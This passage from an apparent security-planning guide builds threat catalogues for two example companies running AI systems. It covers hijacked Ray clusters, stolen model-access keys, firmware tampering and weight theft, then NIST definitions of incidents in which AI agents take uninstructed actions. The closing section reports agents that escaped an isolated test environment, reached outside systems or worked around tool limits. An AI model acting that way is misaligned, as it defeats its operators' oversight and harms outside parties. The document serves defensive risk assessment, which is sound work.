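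| Tampering through firmware or management controllers | Hidden control that survives a reinstallation | The management network, temporary control of a whole machine, or a place in the supply chain |
| Tampering through orchestration software | Control over what every machine runs | The interface that accepts jobs, or an administrator's login |
| Denial of compute | A ransom, or harm to a competitor; nothing if it is an accident | A way to overload the service, stop jobs or cut the power |

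The example assumes that company B rents whole machines, so no other renter runs programs on them at the same time, and that it installs its own orchestration software. The rental firm keeps control of the management controllers.

### NIST's map of an AI data centre

Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, NIST's draft SP 800-239, divide the computing environment of a data centre into four zones:

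- the *access zone*, where users, administrators and customers' requests enter;
- the *management zone*, where administrators configure and monitor the machines;
- the *computing zone*, which contains the accelerators and the fast networks between them;
- the *data storage zone*, which holds training data, models and other files.

The zones show how company B and the rental firm divide responsibility. Company B looks after its own logins, jobs and stored files, but both look after the management zone, because company B's orchestration software runs on machines that the rental firm's controllers can restart or update.

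The draft has 14 headings for threats and challenges, which company B can use as a checklist but shouldn't copy as entries. Some, such as denial of service and firmware integrity, closely match the entries above. Others describe the difficulty of running a very large site or complying with regulations. Prompt injection also has a heading, but it attacks the model's behaviour, so it belongs elsewhere in the catalogue.

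The silent data corruption heading needs an entry outside the six. Some defective chips pass factory tests and later produce wrong results without any error message. Stronger logins won't help because nobody has broken in. The remedies are screening the hardware and repeating or checking calculations. But if company B's model suddenly gets worse, its engineers should consider both a faulty chip and an intruder.

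Guo and Tomlinson list malicious insiders, tampered hardware and attacks on power systems as threats, but they leave buildings, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a separate project. A company that worked only from the draft's solutions could therefore identify a dishonest technician as a threat but find little about how to vet technicians. Company B needs evidence about the rental firm's staff and premises from another source, such as an independent audit.

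### Theft of computing time

The best evidence comes from attacks on Ray, open-source software that spreads AI work across many machines. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes criminals who submitted their own jobs through Ray control panels that the owners had left open to the internet without a login. The attackers looked for clusters with Nvidia A100 accelerators and used only about 60 per cent of the processors to delay detection. On one cluster, a hidden mining program appeared to occupy 23.9 gigabytes of accelerator memory while Ray's own display showed the accelerators as idle. The campaign may have begun in September 2024, more than a year before Lumelsky and Elbaz found it.

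Oligo's researchers also report more than 230,000 Ray servers that anyone can reach from the internet, up from a few thousand in their first investigation. Some of these servers are decoys set up to attract attackers, and the researchers confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised, so the figure is not a count of victims. Oligo also sells protection for such systems. The job histories and malicious programs the researchers recovered are much stronger evidence of compromise than the server count.

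FastNetMon's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025) reports that attackers also used the captured machines to flood other organisations' services with traffic. If this happened to company B, the harm to other organisations would not appear on its rental bill.

Company A has no cluster, but a thief can steal the key it uses to pay for its hosted model. Security firms call this LLMjacking. Sysdig describes a growing market in which attackers hide many stolen accounts behind one server and make money from the access. In a case retold in Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking*, someone used an old administrator's key to create a new account, subscribe it to paid models and start using them. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) points out that such keys attract thieves because they keep working for a long time and often give broad access.

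The theft can also be hard to spot early. Wiz's *LLMjacking via Laravel exploitation* describes attackers who checked what stolen credentials could access without sending the models any real queries, probably to avoid detection. Company A would see nothing unusual on its bill until the thief, or a buyer, began using the key.

Both kinds of theft are rated "Seen in an attack" on one evidence scale and "Anticipated" on the other. Either company would find them credible without running its own test.

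### Reading data from shared hardware

If a data centre operator does not clear an accelerator's memory between jobs, the next tenant may be able to read the previous tenant's data. A tenant might also break out of the software that separates customers and access another customer's memory. Guo and Tomlinson describe both possibilities but cite no experiment or incident for either, so their account supports ratings of at least "Argued" and "Predicted".

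They do cite an experiment on a related attack. *GPUHammer*, a 2025 conference paper by Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, showed that an attacker can change stored bits in a graphics processor's memory and badly damage a model's accuracy. That attack qualifies as "Shown in a laboratory". It alters data instead of reading it, and clearing memory between tenants would not stop it. These differences would normally justify a separate entry. Company B can keep both attacks in one entry while it rents whole machines, because both require another tenant on the same hardware, either at the same time or afterwards. If it moved to shared accelerators, it should split them.

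Company B can avoid sharing a machine with other customers by renting the whole machine, but fragments of its weights or its customers' prompts may still be in memory when the next customer rents it. NIST's control SC-4 requires organisations to prevent unintended transfers of information through shared resources. CSF Tools' *SC-4* lists the control in the moderate and high baselines but not in the low one, so a rental firm that built its security on the low baseline might never have considered the problem.

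Clearing memory doesn't address covert channels, in which someone leaks information through, for example, the timing of operations. The discussion in *SC-4 Information in Shared System Resources* excludes them, so Company B shouldn't record SC-4 as a control against them.

Company B's customers also share its accelerators, but they can only send prompts, not run programs. The company can put an invented phrase in one test customer's prompts and check whether it appears in another's answers. Company A can't run a comparable test on the host's other customers, so it has to rely on the host's evidence.

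### Theft of weights from the cluster

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists the theft of weights among the most damaging events at a data centre that trains advanced models, but gives no example of such a theft. The nearest evidence again comes from Ray. In the first wave of attacks, which Oligo reported in March 2024, intruders stole passwords and other secrets and copied data from running AI jobs. Weights are also stored as files, so an intruder who can read a job's data can often read its weights.

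Company B should therefore rate the theft of weights as "Argued" and "Predicted", and note that attackers have stolen other data by the same route. It shouldn't lower the rating for lack of a public case. Guo notes in *NIST HPC Security Working Group* (2024) that institutions with large computing systems often work in isolation and consider some security information too sensitive to publish.

The weights exist in more than one place. During fine-tuning, the software regularly saves a checkpoint so that it can resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and finds that existing standards don't protect checkpoints well enough. Company B could guard the finished weights carefully and still leave last month's checkpoints in a folder that every engineer can open.

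A thief also doesn't need to copy the file quickly. One of the attackers' remote sessions on a Ray cluster stayed open for 22 hours, long enough to copy a 140-gigabyte model at about 1.8 megabytes a second. That rate might not look unusual on a busy network, so the block on large transfers that company B chose should count the total sent over several days as well as the size of each transfer.

### Tampering through firmware or management controllers

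A management controller can change a server's start-up settings, install firmware and restart the machine, whatever the operating system is doing. Malicious code in the start-up firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk, so whoever plants it may keep control long after company B believes it has removed the malicious code.

In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC management-controller software to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit (CISA, 2025). The flaw lets a remote attacker bypass the login. Eclypsium, the firm that disclosed it, notes in *A Historic First* that it was the first management-controller flaw in the catalogue.

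This is good evidence that somebody has attacked management controllers successfully, but little evidence of what happened next. GCVE (2026), a public database of vulnerabilities, attributes the evidence to a vendor report, gives it 80 per cent confidence and lists the flaw's use in ransomware campaigns as unknown. None of these sources reports that the victim was an AI cluster or that anyone altered a model. Company B should rate takeover of a controller as "Seen in an attack" and "Anticipated", and alteration of its model by this route as "Argued" and "Predicted".

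Renting a whole machine makes this threat worse. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attacks on start-up firmware become feasible when a customer gets full control of a server, as renters of whole machines often do. The previous renter could have left compromised firmware on the machine company B now uses. Company B needs a control whether it rents a whole machine or shares one, since sharing exposes it to the other customers on the machine.

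### Tampering through orchestration software

Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the attackers on Ray used its own scheduling features to run their program on every machine in a cluster. The attackers also stopped owners' jobs and installed login keys for themselves. They were after money, and the researchers don't report any altered models. But someone with the same control could replace the weights that the serving software loads. The takeover is rated "Seen in an attack" and "Anticipated", while altering the model is rated "Argued" and "Predicted", as it is for firmware.

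Ray's maintainers dispute that the weakness is a flaw, because they intend the software only for strictly controlled networks. They have published advice on configuring it safely, but no update removes the weakness. A company could install every security update on time and still leave its cluster open to anyone, so the control requirement has to specify who can reach the interface that accepts jobs.

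This entry also affects the rating of an earlier control, Company B's hash check. The check stops an intruder who can alter only the stored weights, but an intruder who controls the orchestration software could start a different version of the serving software that skips the check. For that intruder, the coverage table should rate the check as "limits" instead of "prevents".

### Denial of compute

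Some attackers on Ray stopped legitimate jobs to free up processors for mining, so denial of compute is "Seen in an attack" and "Anticipated", even though denying compute wasn't their main aim. An attacker could also deny compute by sending requests that need an unusual amount of computation, or a neighbour could do so by using more than its share of a network.

Accidents probably cause more interruptions than attackers do. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware at the largest AI sites fails every day and sometimes every hour, and the loss of one machine can halt a training run that lasts weeks. Failures would be much rarer among company B's 64 accelerators, but an interruption would keep its customers waiting whatever the cause. Attacks and accidents can share an entry because the company needs to restart its jobs after either. The same entry can include limits on compute-heavy requests,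 with a note that they help only against overload and not against hardware failure.

### What 72 hours of misuse costs

Suppose company B pays $2.50 an hour for each accelerator, and a miner takes over all 64 from Friday evening to Monday evening. The stolen time is worth

64 × $2.50 × 72 = $11,520.

The real loss could be higher or lower. If the machines would have stood idle all weekend and the company had already paid for them, it loses almost nothing. If the miner stopped the service, refunds to customers could easily exceed $11,520.

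At the earlier illustrative loss of $3 million, one theft of the weights costs as much as about 260 such weekends. A miner would have to occupy the whole cluster for more than two years to do as much damage.

Intruders who steal computing time may also be able to copy the weights. If more than about 0.4 per cent of them do ($11,520 ÷ $3,000,000), the copying accounts for most of the expected loss. If company B finds a mining program, deleting it and going back to work would therefore deal with only the smaller part of the problem. The engineers should first find out what the intruder could read and what left the network, and replace every key stored on the cluster.

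It also affects which controls are worth buying. An alarm that costs $10,000 a year and cuts the misuse from 72 hours to two would save $11,200 of computing time per incident. On that basis, it would pay for itself only if miners broke in almost every year. If one intruder in 20 would also copy the weights, and the alarm stopped half of those thefts, it would save another $75,000 per incident on average and pay for itself with one break-in every eight or nine years.

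Company A could lose money faster than company B, despite having no accelerators. Brucato, in *LLMjacking*, estimates that stolen access to hosted models could cost a victim $46,000 a day in the worst case, about 12 times the $3,840 that company B's whole cluster costs. Business Standard (2026) describes a recent theft in which the victim may have to pay for the thief's requests, but gives no final bill. Company A's maximum loss depends on the spending and usage limits on its account, which it can look up.

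### What existing standards provide

Section 4 of SP 800-239 offers six groups of solutions, and several match the entries well. Zero trust, the practice of checking every user, device and request even inside the network, would have stopped strangers from submitting jobs to Ray. A hardware root of trust, a tamper-resistant component that verifies software before it runs, protects against altered firmware. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted while a machine processes it, so that even the data centre's operator can't read it. Human approval guards against the release of a wrong or altered model, and frequent checkpoints help recovery after a failure.

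Confidential computing matters most to company B, because its coverage table had no control against a rental technician who copies the weights through the management software. Confidential computing would limit that threat, but it wouldn't help against an intruder who gets into the protected software itself, since that software has to read the weights.

Few of these solutions are specific enough for an assessor to check. For example, Guo and Tomlinson write that the gateway for incoming AI requests "should be rigorously monitored and secured", but they don't say what would meet that standard. They don't claim that their list is complete, and the draft is meant as groundwork for detailed guidelines.

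More precise wording is available in SP 800-234, NIST's overlay for high-performance computing, meaning the large clusters used for science and for training AI. NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026) announced the final version on 4 May. It starts from the moderate baseline and adapts 60 controls. Three pieces of guidance in the 2025 draft, by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025), bear directly on company B:

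- Clear users' data from an accelerator before the next user gets it (SC-4).
- Let only system administrators into the management zone (AC-2).
- Give administrators a separate, approved route into that zone, which ordinary users don't share (AC-17(4)).

The third would have kept an exposed Ray control panel off the internet.

Two other suggestions from Guo and colleagues need care. The first is that scanning one of several identical machines may be enough, which saves effort. That scan finds a flaw all the machines share, but would miss malicious firmware on the others. The second is to give logs from the computing zone the lowest priority, along with those from storage. This is reasonable when logging slows the machines down, but mining happens in the computing zone, so company B needs another way to measure what its accelerators are doing.

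The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards, including SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of data centres that train advanced models. It found that the standards remain useful but don't suit these clusters in several ways. Most traffic flows between machines inside the cluster, where firewalls at the edge can't inspect it. A compromised management controller or scheduler can endanger every machine at once. The standards also lack a shared vocabulary for events such as checkpoint tampering. The foundation recommends starting from NIST's high-impact baseline and giving the management network the strictest protection.

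Its analysis covers only data centres with a single owner and a single tenant, so it leaves out neighbours and previous renters. Guo and colleagues likewise suggest that a system with several tenants may need its own overlay. SP 800-239 discusses tenants at length but gives few checkable controls for them. A company like company B, which rents part of someone else's data centre, therefore has to write many of its own requirements.

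### Verdicts for company A

Compute compromise dropped out of company A's catalogue when it was one broad class. Split into six, it brings back two entries, for stolen use of the host's computing and for loss of service. The company needs controls of its own for both:

- The account with the model host must refuse further requests once a day's charges reach $500. To test this, the company lowers the limit to $1 and sends requests until the host refuses one.
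- If the host gives no answer for 15 minutes, the application must send new emails to a queue that staff read. To test this, the company blocks the connection to the host.

The spending limit depends on the second requirement, because a thief who uses up the day's $500 also stops the support agent. If the host offers a warning but no firm limit, the company needs someone on call who can cancel the key.

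The other four entries become one requirement, that the host supply an independent assessor's report every year on how it clears shared memory, protects weights, checks firmware and restricts access to its management and orchestration software. Company A should check which machines and services the report covers, since one that covered only the host's offices would be irrelevant. Company A doesn't need technical controls against these four attacks, because it couldn't install them.

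### Verdicts for company B

All six entries are credible enough for company B to need a control, though it can't provide every control itself. It uses expected loss to decide on the entries for computing time and denial of compute. For the other entries, a successful attack could harm customers, so the company names the attackers it means to stop: outside criminals, other renters and a dishonest technician at the rental firm. It doesn't claim to stop the most capable states.

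| Entry | Requirement | Provider | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of computing time | An alarm must reach an engineer within 30 minutes if an accelerator is working and no approved job explains it. The measurement must not come from the orchestration software | Company B | Run a harmless program outside the orchestration software |
| Shared hardware | No other renter may use a machine during the rental, and the firm must clear all accelerator memory before the next one does | Rental firm | Leave a known pattern in memory, return the machine, rent it again through a test account and look for the pattern |
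| Theft of weights | Servers that hold weights or checkpoints must send no more than 10 gigabytes a week to unapproved destinations | Company B | Try to copy out a 140-gigabyte dummy file, first at once and then slowly over three days |
| Firmware and management controllers | Company B's software must refuse to load weights on a machine without a signed record that its firmware matches an approved version. The machine's controller must be unreachable from any tenant's network | Both | Present a record with one wrong version; try to reach a controller from a rented machine |
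| Orchestration software | The software must refuse any job without a verified login and any connection from outside the administrators' network | Company B | Try each forbidden route, then submit a permitted job, which must run |
| Denial of compute | Fine-tuning must resume after the loss of any machine, with no more than one hour's work lost | Company B | Switch off a machine during a trial run |

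The alarm in the first row must use measurements that don't come from Ray, because Ray's display failed to show the hidden miner. Management controllers record each machine's power use, so the rental firm may already have suitable figures.

Company B should put the rental firm's duties in the contract. SP 800-239 is voluntary for private companies, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (Wiley Rein, 2026) notes that the final version may be included in federal purchasing rules and commercial contracts. A customer with 64 accelerators may have little influence over a large rental firm. If the firm refuses to supply firmware records, company B can choose another supplier, or accept the risk for a fixed period and record why. Confidential computing would be only a partial substitute. It could protect the weights from someone who controls the rest of the machine, but could not keep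 the service running if that person switched the machine off.

The company also decides against one control, a second cluster of the same size ready to take over at any moment. It would cost about $1.4 million a year (64 × $2.50 × 8,760 hours), far more than company B expects to lose through interruptions. The company therefore accepts the risk of an outage, tells customers how long one might last, and asks another rental firm what capacity it could provide at short notice. Guo and colleagues also note that many organisations can't afford a spare system, and suggest using a cloud provider or a similar institution instead.

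Each verdict should include the evidence that would reopen it.

| Entry | Evidence for stricter controls | Evidence for lighter controls |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of computing time | An unexplained job on company B's cluster, or a sudden rise in company A's bill | Several years of independent measurements with no unexplained use |
| Shared hardware | A successful theft of data on the same type of accelerator; a move to shared machines | Company B buys its own machines and never passes them on |
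| Theft of weights | A confirmed theft from a similar company; a model that could help someone do serious harm | Company B publishes its weights, which leaves only tampering to worry about |
| Firmware and management controllers | An attack that altered a model by this route; a flaw in the controllers that the rental firm uses | Signed records from every machine, which an outside tester has failed to forge |
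| Orchestration software | A way around the login; customers gaining permission to run their own programs | Company B stops running its own scheduler, in which case the duty moves to a supplier |
| Denial of compute | A customer that depends on the service for something urgent, such as medical advice | Customers who can comfortably wait a day for answers |

A company should be slower to act on the entries in the right-hand column than on those in the left, because years without unexplained use may only mean that the alarm deters miners. The strongest reasons to lighten a control are changes to the system itself, such as publishing the weights, because they remove what the attacker wanted.

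## Revising the catalogue when the evidence changes

For each of its verdicts on compute compromise, company B lists the evidence that would lead it to reconsider. This helps only if someone notices the evidence and has the authority to act on it. A fixed review date is a useful fallback, but a company that reviews its catalogue only once a year will respond to new evidence six months late on average.

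### What should trigger a review

| Trigger | What to reopen | What to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| An incident, here or elsewhere | Entries with the same source, target or route | Could anyone get the same access to this system? |
| A published attack | Entries that rely on the defence it defeated | Did the experiment assume access that nobody has here? |
| A new model capability | Entries the team ruled out as too difficult | Was the old reason "nobody can" or "nobody would"? |
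| A new tool, data source or supplier | The system diagram, then every entry at the changed boundary | What can the system now read, change or send? |
| A new edition of a source list | Entries that cite the list | Has the meaning changed, or only the name? |
| Faulty evidence | Ratings that depend on it | Would the rating stand without it? |

Faulty evidence is the easiest trigger to overlook. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether a firm that tests AI systems could tell a customer, three months later, which of its tests had used a misconfigured environment. In company A's record for the hidden-email attack, 6 of 200 test emails succeeded. If the testers later found that their copy of the agent lacked one of the real agent's filters, company A could correct the rating only if it had kept a record of the configuration.

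NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments from formal notification of an authority. A company probably hears of incidents sooner through the informal exchange than through formal notification, but the news has been checked less. Such news is a good reason to open a review, but the team should usually wait for a documented account before changing a rating.

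AI developers can be slow to notify the victims of a breach. In TechRadar's opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security firm executive writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents' breach there. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. An organisation that deletes its logs after 90 days would have had six days left to save the evidence in the first case, and would already have deleted it in the second. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, a US Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

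The company also has to know what it runs. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a NIST workshop report that stresses the need for detailed records of models, data sources, agents, identities and outside suppliers. Without such records, company A couldn't tell whether an attack on a particular model was relevant to its own agent. Its contract should also require the host to announce model changes.

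### Who decides, and how ratings move

An editor working alone can correct wording and add evidence. Changing a rating requires two assessors, and adding or removing a control requirement requires approval from the person who would be accountable for the loss. In an emergency, the security engineer on duty should be able to impose temporary protection and ask for approval afterwards.

The US Department of Education keeps a simple public record of such decisions. Its *Information Technology (IT) System and Information Integrity (SI) Standard* (2025) has a signature block for the chief information security officer and a table of every version. The department revised another standard, its *Information Technology (IT) Incident Response (IR) Standard* (2023), 17 days after the first draft, partly because of an executive order, and next revised it a year later as an annual update. A threat catalogue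 needs both scheduled updates and revisions prompted by outside events.

Raising a rating should be easier than lowering it, because a rating that is too low can leave a system exposed without anyone noticing, while one that is too high wastes money until the next review. One well-documented case is enough to raise a rating if a relevant threat source could get the same access to the system under review. To lower a rating, the team needs a positive reason, such as an error in the original evidence, the removal of a feature, or a test in which an attack failed that would very probably have succeeded if the threat were real.

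New evidence often changes a threat's rating on only one of the two evidence scales. Suppose another retailer tells company A that it received emails with hidden instructions, which its agent ignored. The threat's relevance rises from "Predicted" to "Expected", but its technical evidence rating stays the same. The team then applies its decision rule again, because a higher rating doesn't automatically require another control.

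### How long existing systems have to comply

A new system should meet a new requirement before it goes into service. The deadline for an existing system should depend on how much harm a delay would cause.

Suppose a confirmed theft at a similar company leads company B to raise its estimate of the probability that an engineer will steal its weights to 12 per cent a year. The interface it postponed would now prevent $108,000 in expected losses a year beyond what the transfer block prevents (0.12 × 0.3 × $3 million). That is more than its additional cost of $72,000, so company B should build it. Each month of delay costs $9,000 in expected losses and saves $6,000 in running costs, a net cost of $3,000. Paying a contractor an extra $20,000 to finish one month sooner would therefore cost more than it saves.

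This calculation is unsuitable if the harm would fall on customers or an attack is under way. The company should then restrict or switch off the affected feature within a day or two, even if the permanent control takes months. For the permanent control, it might reasonably allow 30 days for a change to its own settings and six months for one that a supplier has to build. A team that misses the deadline needs a signed risk acceptance with an end date.

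### Identifiers, reasons and retirement

Contracts, test reports and risk acceptances refer to catalogue entries, so each entry needs an identifier that never changes. A plain number such as T-014 is best, because a code such as "INJECTION-HIGH-2" will be wrong as soon as the team changes the threat's class or rating.

Every decision also needs a dated reason. "Excluded on 3 November 2026 because the agent cannot send data to outsiders" shows which change would reverse the exclusion.

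A company may retire an entry when the threat no longer has a target, or when another entry fully covers it. For example, Company B could retire its entry for the theft of weights if it published them. Before removing the controls for a retired threat, the company should check its coverage table, because the same controls may also address other threats.

A catalogue should keep retired entries visible and never reuse their numbers. NIST's notice on the withdrawn draft *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2024) is a good model. In it, NIST gives the original date, the withdrawal date and the document that followed, and explains that it keeps the draft only for historical purposes. A catalogue should also give the reason for retiring an entry. Secure Controls Framework similarly keeps a row in one crosswalk for AC-03(01), a control that NIST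 has withdrawn, and marks it "Withdrawn" with no links. Someone who finds the old code in a contract can then see that NIST withdrew it, whereas if the row were missing they might suspect a typing error.

### How NIST's taxonomy changed

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning shows how much a catalogue's sources can change. NIST marked its early draft, IR 8269 (2019), obsolete in March 2023 and replaced it with a draft numbered AI 100-2. The November 2026 draft is SP 2400-102, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as building on the "historical" AI 100-2 series. A reference that gives only the document number could lead readers to an obsolete edition.

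In the 2025 edition, NIST also renamed the "Abuse" class of attacks "Misuse" to cover a wider range of exploits, as Vassilev explained in SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*. The class now includes jailbreaks. If a company had linked a control to "Abuse" and only replaced the word, its crosswalk would list the control as working against jailbreaks, even though nobody had checked whether it did.

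The treatment of agents changed most between the 2025 edition and the new draft.

| | 2025 edition | November 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Number | AI 100-2 E2025 | SP 2400-102 E2026 |
| Place of agents | One section of less than a page | The main focus |
| Index | One, for predictive and generative AI, with no entry specific to agents | A general index and a separate one for attacks on agents |

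Using the 2025 edition, company A would file the hidden-email attack under indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015). It might add "Compromising connected resources" (NISTAML.039), the entry closest to an attack on an agent's tools. Once the new edition is final, the index for agents may have a better match, which company A can add beside its links to the 2025 edition.

What a changed code does to a crosswalk depends on the kind of change.

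| Change to the code | Effect on the crosswalk | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| New name, same meaning | Links work, but searches for the new name fail | Add the new name |
| Split into narrower codes | The old link is too broad or leads nowhere | Reread the threat and choose the codes that fit |
| Merged with another code | A control seems to cover more than it does | Note which part the control addresses |
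| Removed | The link visibly fails | Find the successor, or cite the dated edition |
| Reused for another threat | The link works but is wrong | Compare names as well as codes |

Reuse is the most dangerous of these changes because software that checks for broken links won't detect it.

The codes need to be used carefully even within one edition. The 2025 index by Vassilev and colleagues has three separate codes for model poisoning that harms availability, harms integrity or comes through the supply chain. In its January outline for the overlay, NIST linked least privilege only to the availability code, NISTAML.011, although limiting access should help against all three. Prompt injection has a single code that appears under four kinds of harm, so the code alone doesn't show what the attacker achieved.

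The new focus on agents may not help a company that worries about its agent doing harm without an attacker. The 2025 edition explicitly excludes failures that occur without adversarial use, and NIST describes the draft as focused on attacks on agents. Such a company needs another source for these failures.

### The AI system as a threat source

Until 2026, a company could reasonably classify harm caused by its own agent as software failure. Several developers then disclosed that their agents had reached outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI published a technical report in August on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had reached real systems, according to SC Media. TechRadar counts about 30 disclosed cases of unauthorised actions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and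 October, about half of which reached an outside party. Its writer estimates the true number at over 80, but provides no list to check it against.

These cases are not all independent evidence. Irregular, a firm that runs such tests, said that its customers' disclosures all traced to one problem in one test scenario. Anthropic's figures also don't give a useful rate. Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, but most of those runs may have had no route to an outside system, so the rate among runs that did could be much higher.

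The cases also have different causes. In one of OpenAI's tests, run by Irregular, the name of a fictional target happened to match a real website, and the model attacked the real site. The people who set up the test had told the model that it had no internet access. This case is mainly evidence of human error. In the Hugging Face case, the agents left an environment that was meant to isolate them, which is much better evidence that an AI system can itself be a threat source.

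On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of agents. Under their definition, as reproduced by the National Law Review, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but must serve to define the intended task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

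| Case | Uninstructed? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes company A's agent disclose a customer's details | No, an attacker directed it | No |
| The agent confuses two customers' orders | Yes | Doubtful: it made a mistake within its task |
| The agent cannot open an account with its own tool and finds another way in | Yes | Yes, if the action is significant |
| A test's fictional target turns out to be a real website | Doubtful, since the test told the agent to attack that name | Doubtful |

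A control incident can involve human error, since the agencies' examples include an agent that exploits a weakness somebody created by mistake. People can disagree about what counts as "significant", so a company that adopts the definition should write down its own threshold.

The agencies do not count prompt injection as a control incident. In a control incident the AI system is the source, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the system or its information is the target. With prompt injection, the source is whoever wrote the malicious instruction, and the agent is their tool. The agencies exclude models with a deliberately planted backdoor for the same reason. In January 2026, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* had already distinguished malicious data and insecure models from harmful actions that occur without any adversarial input.

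The separation also suits a catalogue, which gives threats their own entries when they need different controls.

TechRadar calls the exclusion a blind spot for the organisations that suffer the harm. The criticism is fair for incident response, because company A's customers lose the same data either way. On the first day, investigators may not know whether a hidden instruction existed, so the company should record the cause as undetermined and preserve the evidence for both possibilities. The company should also watch the wording of its contracts, because the National Law Review expects the definition to influence it. For example, a host that promised to report only "SI control incidents" would not have to report a prompt injection.

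But the criticism isn't a good reason to merge the two threats, because NIST is considering separate guidance for each. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a planned update to NIST's incident guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The second part would cover both misuse by people and unintended actions by agents, so the company may have to revise its classification again.

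The top grade for technical evidence, "Seen in an attack", applies only when a hostile person or group is involved. For threats that don't involve one, the equivalent grade is "Seen in an incident".

| Organisation and threat | Technical evidence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer: its own agent exceeds its limits during testing | Seen in an incident | Confirmed if it has had such a case; Expected if only its peers have |
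| Company B: another organisation's agent breaks into its servers | Seen in an incident | Anticipated, or Expected if it counts Hugging Face as a peer |
| Company B: its own model exceeds its limits | Argued | N/A while the company gives it no tools |
| Company A: its support agent works around a limit on its tools | Argued | Predicted |

A frontier developer clearly needs controls, because the cases involve systems and tests like its own. Under the October practices, which are written mainly for such developers, training or testing should start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk.

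Company B resembles the victim more than the developer. It should add "another organisation's AI agent" as a source in its existing entries for intrusion. The routes probably stay the same. In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, the security consultant Jen Waltz says that AI "didn't invent a new class of attack" but carried out old ones at speed. Company B's alarm may take 30 minutes to reach an engineer, which is soon enough for a miner who stays all weekend but perhaps not for a group of agents. The company should put the threat from its own model on the watch list and reopen it before letting any agent manage the cluster.

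For **company A**, the 2026 cases are weak evidence. Its agent looks up orders and writes emails, whereas many of the disclosed cases came from tests of hacking ability. The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as saying the practices are aimed particularly at "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". The coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 is a closer comparison, though it too had far more powerful tools than company A's agent. The relevance rating comes from joint guidance by CISA and its partners, who warn organisations adopting agents about "emergent behaviors" (behaviour that nobody designed).

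Company A can now record the reclassification.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old entry | T-014: the agent discloses customer data without an attacker. Source: software failure |
| New entries | T-014: the agent confuses two customers. Source: software failure. T-031: the agent works around a limit on its tools to finish a task. Source: the AI system |
| Reason | The 2026 disclosures show that agents can exceed their limits without an attacker, and the two threats need different tests |
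| Evidence for T-031 | Argued; Predicted |
| Controls | The lookup restriction applies to both. T-014 also needs tests with similar names, and T-031 needs tests with tasks the agent is not allowed to complete |
| Existing references | Someone rereads every document that cites T-014 and adds T-031 where it applies |
| Decision | Head of security, 9 December 2026 |
| Deadline | First test by 31 January 2027; no new tools for the agent until then |
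| Reasons to reconsider | A new model or tool; a reported case with a similar agent; a change to the official definition |

For the first test of T-031, company A could give a copy of the agent 200 ordinary requests that it can't complete without opening someone else's account. The lookup tool should refuse every attempt, and the agent should pass the request to staff. The testers need to count the attempts as well as the refusals. If the agent tries 40 times and the tool refuses every time, the control has worked, but the threat is much more credible than it was before the test.
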